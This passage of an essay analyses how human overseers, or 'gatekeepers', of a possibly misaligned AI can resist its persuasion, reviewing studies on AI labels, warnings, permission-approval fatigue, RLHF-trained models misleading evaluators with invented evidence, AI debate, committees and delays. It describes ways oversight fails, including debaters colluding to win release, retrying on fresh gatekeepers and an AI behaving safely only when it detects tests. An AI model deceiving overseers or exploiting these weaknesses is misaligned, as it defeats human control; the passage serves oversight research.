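The easiest precaution is to tell people what they are dealing with, but telling them only that it is an AI achieves almost nothing. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports the labelling experiment that Hedrih described. The messages moved people by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label changed that by about a tenth of a point compared with no label, though the true difference could be almost two points in either direction. The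 label called the author an "expert AI model", which may have reassured people as much as it warned them. The messages also dealt with little-discussed policies on which few people had firm views.

In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling an AI-generated image reduced people's belief in the claim it implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, while an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it. A gatekeeper who is shown a test log or a recording of a meeting should therefore care a great deal whether the AI generated it.

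Telling people what the AI is trying to do has a much larger effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. A third saw no notice, a third saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and the rest saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions. These told it what to argue for and how to persuade, and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

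| What people saw | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Participants learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98 percent in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5 percent remembered seeing one. Those who read the instructions did learn something, and they argued back more, wrote slightly more messages and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the notice worked better or worse on people who had opposed the policy at the start, as a gatekeeper would.

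Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Judging by these results, the rule will do little against persuasion. A rule requiring companies to disclose a chatbot's purpose would do more, but it would depend on their honesty. Nobody could write such a notice for a misaligned superintelligence, because its developers would not have given it its goal and might not know what it was.

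A vaguer warning might be enough. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of 3,208 American participants that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present one side of an issue. The participants then talked to a model that usually argued against their own view. On average, the warning cut the change in their opinions by 48 percent, and the true figure is probably between 37 and 60 percent. Telling people which side the model would take made no detectable difference. The warning also didn't noticeably reduce their trust in AI in general.

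The 48 percent is an average of percentages across many topics. In points, the warning reduced the shift by about 2.1, while the average shift without a warning was 8.4, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter. The two averages probably weight the two experiments differently. By either measure, a one-paragraph warning reduced the shift.

In one experiment, a warning did little to protect people from a chatbot's persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro let 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a catalogue, a fifth of which they had secretly designated as sponsored. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2 percent of people chose one. When the researchers warned people beforehand and put a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5 percent still did. The difference could be due to chance, and the warning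 probably reduced the chatbot's influence by less than half.

These readers had little reason to resist. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these books were as good as the others on average, and no reader had come with an opinion to defend. A gatekeeper has a view and a reason to hold on to it. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, the share of readers who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7 percent, which suggests that an AI may lose some influence if it has to avoid looking pushy.

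None of these warnings made people immune. Those who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved by 6.3 points after a few messages, although that figure is a before-and-after change and may include some drift that the chatbot didn't cause. A gatekeeper who halved the credit she gave each claim would also be only partly safe. In the claim-counting example, cutting the ratio from 1.1 to 1.05 would leave her at 72 percent after 37 claims, still below her threshold. The AI would need 63 claims instead of 32 to reach it, but could write the extra claims quickly.

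### Arguing back

People may lower their guard with an AI because they see no point in arguing with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model tried to change people's minds on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed they were talking to another person argued back more than those who knew it was an AI, and the model persuaded them less. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but think an AI's position is fixed. People who don't argue also miss the chance to strengthen their original view by rehearsing their reasons for it.

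Research by Lu and Tormala, which Stanford (2025) reported, similarly suggests that attributing opposing arguments to an AI can make people less defensive about them. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an earlier study in which conversation was about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. The effect may depend on the subject. The effect also disappeared in Tomaino's experiments when participants got a message they couldn't answer, which is consistent with the failure of labels on written messages.

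The difference shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, or gave them the goal of persuading it. So a gatekeeper could give herself a goal, such as convincing the AI that it ought to stay in the box. This is the opposite of Alexander's advice to nod and ignore everything. Having such a goal would probably help against present systems, since the people who read the chatbot's instructions also argued more and changed their views less.

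Arguing back looks riskier against a superintelligence, because each objection shows the AI what still worries the gatekeeper and gives it a chance to reply. Even current models can defend an answer more strongly the more people challenge it. MIT Sloan describes a study in which this happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned a model to check its answer to a business case. The resulting advice was to check such answers outside the chat. Arguing back also protects both mistaken and correct views, because it works by making people rehearse what they already think.

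### Practice against weaker attacks

Inoculation lets people practise on a weak version of an attack, whereas a warning only tells them that one may come. The psychologist William McGuire proposed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies it to AI and argues that people need to experience how AI goes wrong as well as read about it. It cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which resistance extended to arguments that the training had not covered. A gatekeeper would need this broader resistance, because nobody can show her a weakened version of an argument that only a superintelligence could invent.

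Spotting a trick doesn't always improve judgement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation made them better at recognising emotional manipulation. It did not make them better at telling true from false unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from posts and videos, which are an easier test than an AI that mixes helpful answers with manipulative ones and waits for a reply to each.

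A warning may also need to come early. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, the people who changed their minds shifted mostly early in the conversation, so a warning shown only after the AI did something suspicious might come too late. Software that flagged manipulative moves as they happened would be quicker than a review of the transcript afterwards, but it would have to recognise them. Neither the software nor the gatekeeper would have an example to go by if the AI used a technique that no human had seen before.

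*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies an interface that points out manipulation during a conversation. It warns that such tools could become a "protective honeypot" by reassuring users that it is safe to keep talking when they would be better off leaving. A gatekeeper who sees these alerts, has practised and has a good record against weaker systems has more reason than most people to think she can safely continue.

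## How reliable overseers are when the AI has a stake in the verdict

An overseer's good record against weaker systems is reassuring only if someone has counted her mistakes, both when she approved something harmful and when she refused something safe. Most persuasion experiments measure opinions rather than verdicts.

### Approval when nobody is arguing

People approve many harmful requests even when nobody tries to persuade them, at least when the requests come often and look routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an AI assistant that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, approve 97 percent of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test how carefully people check requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers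 to do coding work, and one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests.

If people approve 97 of every 100 ordinary requests and 86 of every 100 dangerous ones, an approval is only about 1.1 times as likely for an ordinary request as for a dangerous one, so it is almost no evidence that a request is safe. A refusal is stronger evidence of danger because it is about 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous request as for an ordinary one. These ratios are rough because one rate comes from real users and the other from paid testers.

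The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and real users may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Users do look harder at some things. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, although many of them may have wanted something different. A decision to release an AI is more like approving a plan than approving one command in a long series.

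Making rules in advance doesn't help much if the rule is "ask me". In one part of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for what an AI agent could do. The agent still carried out 148 actions that overstepped its task, and users had approved 133 of them when it asked. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the AI makes its request, as does a gatekeeper's resolution to judge every request on its merits.

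*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people get used to requests and stop reading them. It cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause this fatigue or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. It also cites evidence from Anthropic that experienced users let more actions through automatically but interrupt the AI more often, so a high approval rate doesn't always mean nobody is watching.

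These figures are a baseline for an AI that isn't trying to get a particular answer. The model that pressured a software maintainer was trying to get one, in a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on in October 2026.

### When training rewards approval

An AI can become better at winning approval without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters make mistakes, this also rewards wrong answers that look right.

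In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. The models they used were small and modest for their time. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the story, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

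| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with ratings specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with ratings of general chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. On the reading task, the trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics that weren't in the story. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the three to five tests that evaluators typically wrote. Wen and colleagues had rewarded it for passing each problem's two simplest tests, to imitate human checking. The students who evaluated these programs spent slightly longer on them than on programs from before the training, so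 they weren't just being lazy.

In the main follow-up, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The model that predicted ratings never saw the stories, so the model answering the questions could hardly learn to do more than sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent in the only one of the three settings they reran. They didn't repeat the human evaluations. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but think the original set-up greatly exaggerated the effect.

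Their criticism makes the experiment weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading models, but the results are still useful evidence about overseers. The readers had the whole story, unlike the model, and still accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. A misaligned superintelligence could write a misleading argument without faulty training software.

The three-minute time limit probably accounts for many of the mistakes. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which would take sixteen minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Wen and colleagues took the correct answers from readers who had no time limit, so people could evidently do the task given enough time. An overseer may not have enough time if the AI produces documents faster than she can read them.

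### Whether listeners notice false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's suspicions were almost useless for deciding when to check claims, which matters for an overseer who lacks the time to check everything. After the conversations in their 2026 experiments, participants rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between this rating and the actual share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with changes of opinion.

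The participants had no duty to catch errors, and many of the errors may have been too small for anyone to call lies. An overseer who can look things up should do better.

The overseer could pick claims to check at random, rather than wait until she feels suspicious. Suppose an AI makes 37 checkable claims, as it did in a typical conversation in those experiments, and four are false. If she checks five at random, she has a 46 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. If she checks fifteen, the chance is 89 percent. But random checks only catch false claims, so they would miss an AI that misled her by leaving things out.

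### Setting two AIs against each other

Another AI could do the checking. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AIs answer a question, then take turns making short statements to convince a human judge. Only one can win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they present as a hypothesis to test.

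The mathematical version shows how a weak judge could catch a much stronger liar. Suppose one AI, Alice, states how many primes there are among the first 2²⁰ whole numbers (about a million). The judge can't count them, so Alice must also give a figure for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either the halves don't add up to it or the figure for at least one half is wrong, and the other AI, Bob, identifies the error. Alice then splits the half he disputes in two, and so on. After twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

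Irving and colleagues prove that if two AIs debate with perfect play, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. If a single AI instead gives an answer with supporting evidence, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Most experts think NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

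Human judges don't follow fixed rules, and most questions don't divide as neatly as counting primes. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they already wanted to. They also took seriously Yudkowsky's idea that an AI could talk someone into something dangerous through text. But they thought one short sentence was unlikely to do this, so if the rules kept statements short, the other debater would have time to point out the attempt and win.

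*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes early experiments with people in which debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on questions about long texts.

Longer debates between AIs worked much better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about short science-fiction stories they had not read. Two AIs that could see the story argued for different answers over three rounds. For comparison, the study also tested a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. People were right 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent with one adviser and 88 percent with a debate.

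Later experiments found smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, a subject many already had strong views on. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percent with a debate and fell by 1.3 percent with a single adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could easily be chance, but the judges became more confident.

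Debate reliably beats a lone adviser in these studies, but an accuracy of 57.6 percent is not much better than tossing a coin. Judges' confidence was some guide to which verdicts to trust. Across the debates that Carro and colleagues used for this analysis, judges who were at least 85 percent confident were right three-quarters of the time. That would still be far too unreliable for overseeing a superintelligence.

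### When a more persuasive debater helps

Khan and colleagues also made their AIs more persuasive, mainly by having each one write several arguments and using the one that another model found most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers did. The judges in these comparisons were AI models, so it is less certain that the pattern holds for people.

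A lone adviser with the wrong answer has no opponent, so extra skill helps it mislead the judge. In a debate, both sides gain skill, and the one with the right answer has better material to work with. Khan and colleagues measured persuasive skill with Elo ratings, the chess ranking system, in which a lead of d points gives a 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) chance of winning. To illustrate with invented numbers, if having the right answer is worth 200 points, an honest debater beats an equally skilled opponent 76 percent of the time, but beats one who is 400 points more skilled only 24 percent of the time. A human expert arguing against a superintelligence would be in roughly that second position, or a worse one.

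The judge also needs something she can check. In the science-fiction experiment, debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was right. Carro and colleagues' debates had no such software, which may help explain their smaller gains, though the questions and judges were different too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

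Even an equally skilled opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Google DeepMind's paper calls this an obfuscated argument. In the prime-counting game, Bob wins because he can always tell which half of the range contains the error. If he had to guess, he would need to be right twenty times in a row, which would happen about once in a million games.

The two debaters might also collude, as *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns. Two copies of a boxed AI would be a poor choice to debate its release, because the copy arguing against release could lose on purpose to get out. Having only one winner protects the gatekeeper only if the AIs care more about winning than about getting out.

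Debate may also become less effective as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work comparing four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but all four became less successful as the AI grew stronger.

In the science-fiction experiment, people were no more accurate when they could question the debaters than when they read a finished transcript. If that holds for a gatekeeper, she could read a debate without talking to the AIs, and they would have no chance to adapt their arguments to her objections.

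### Committees and repeated attempts

The simplest arrangement is a single gatekeeper, which relies on the AI either having no argument that works on this particular person or getting very few chances to try. Suppose a dangerous AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading any one gatekeeper. If release requires the agreement of five people whose mistakes are independent, the chance that it persuades all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

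Independence here means that an argument that persuades one member is no more likely than any other argument to persuade the rest. A superintelligence might find arguments that persuade everyone. If 2 percent of its attempts produce such an argument, the committee fails at least 2 percent of the time, however many members it has. In the last column below, each member still fails 10 percent of the time overall, but 2 of those 10 percentage points come from arguments that persuade everyone.

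| Members who must all agree | Failure rate if mistakes are independent | Failure rate if 2% of attempts convince everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

With shared weaknesses, the second member does most of the good and the fourth and fifth add almost nothing.

Real overseers do seem to share weaknesses. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands. The human testers caught only six of these, or 5 percent, compared with 13.6 percent overall. If people and software had made independent mistakes, the testers should have caught about sixteen, so the commands that fooled one were evidently more likely to fool the other.

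Voting was the most accurate arrangement that Carro and colleagues tried with human judges. A majority vote after a debate was right 62.5 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3 percent of the time. But individual judges in those debates were right about 61 percent of the time, so voting itself added little. If such judges made mistakes independently, a majority of three would be right about 67 percent of the time. There were too few groups to be sure that the votes fell short of this, but judges making the same mistakes would make the votes less accurate.

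Discussion didn't help those human judges either. Carro and colleagues had panels of three AI judges, all using the same model, reach a consensus through discussion. The panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent, mainly because panels that started with a correct majority switched to the wrong answer. A committee should therefore probably vote in private before its members discuss the case. This also stops the AI from winning over one persuasive member who then convinces the others.

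The voting rule also matters. If three votes out of five were enough for release, the failure rate with independent mistakes would be about 0.9 percent, more than 800 times the rate under unanimity. But unanimity blocks more safe AIs. If each member approved 95 of every 100 safe AIs and their mistakes were independent, all five would approve only about 77.

The AI may also get to try again. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If instead one gatekeeper in a hundred will always give in and the others never will, a hundred attempts on the same gatekeeper are no more likely to succeed than one, but a hundred attempts on different gatekeepers still give the AI a 63 percent chance. Replacing a tired gatekeeper with a fresh one, or letting the AI appeal to someone else after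 each refusal, might therefore help the AI.

### Delays, rewording and outside evidence

A delay before the decision, such as a lock that stays shut for a month, relies on the AI's influence fading before the gatekeeper can act on it. A delay is most useful against guilt, excitement or an invented emergency. It helps less against a false belief that she has no reason to revisit, and an AI she has trusted for months can wait out the delay. The AI must also be unable to contact her during that time, or it can renew its influence. She could use the time to show the argument to somebody who has never talked to the AI, which would help more than only waiting.

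A weaker AI could also reword everything before the gatekeeper reads it. This assumes that the danger lies in the stronger AI's exact words, tone or timing, which rewording would remove. It would be a good defence against a hidden string of words that compels people to obey, if such a thing exists, but a much poorer one against a misleading selection of facts, because an accurate rewording would keep the facts. The weaker AI might also garble a proof it didn't understand, or the stronger AI might manipulate it into passing on the original message. Also cutting the message to a few sentences would remove more of the stronger AI's influence, but it might remove details the gatekeeper needs to find a mistake.

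Only one of these protections, evidence that the AI did not supply, gives the gatekeeper a better reason for her verdict. The others mostly limit what the AI can do to her. Her colleagues must both run the tests and summarise the results, because the AI would regain much of its influence if it wrote the summary.

Outside tests can fail without anyone tampering with them. Wen and colleagues tried a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write faulty programs, but it did little better than guessing on the misleading programs in Wen and colleagues' study. A test that works on known kinds of bad behaviour may not work on a kind that nobody planned.

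Relying on outside evidence also assumes that the AI can't influence or recognise the tests. If a dangerous AI can tell when it is being tested, it can behave exactly as a safe one would. Safe and dangerous AIs are then equally likely to pass, so neither a pass nor the AI's own assurances are evidence of safety.
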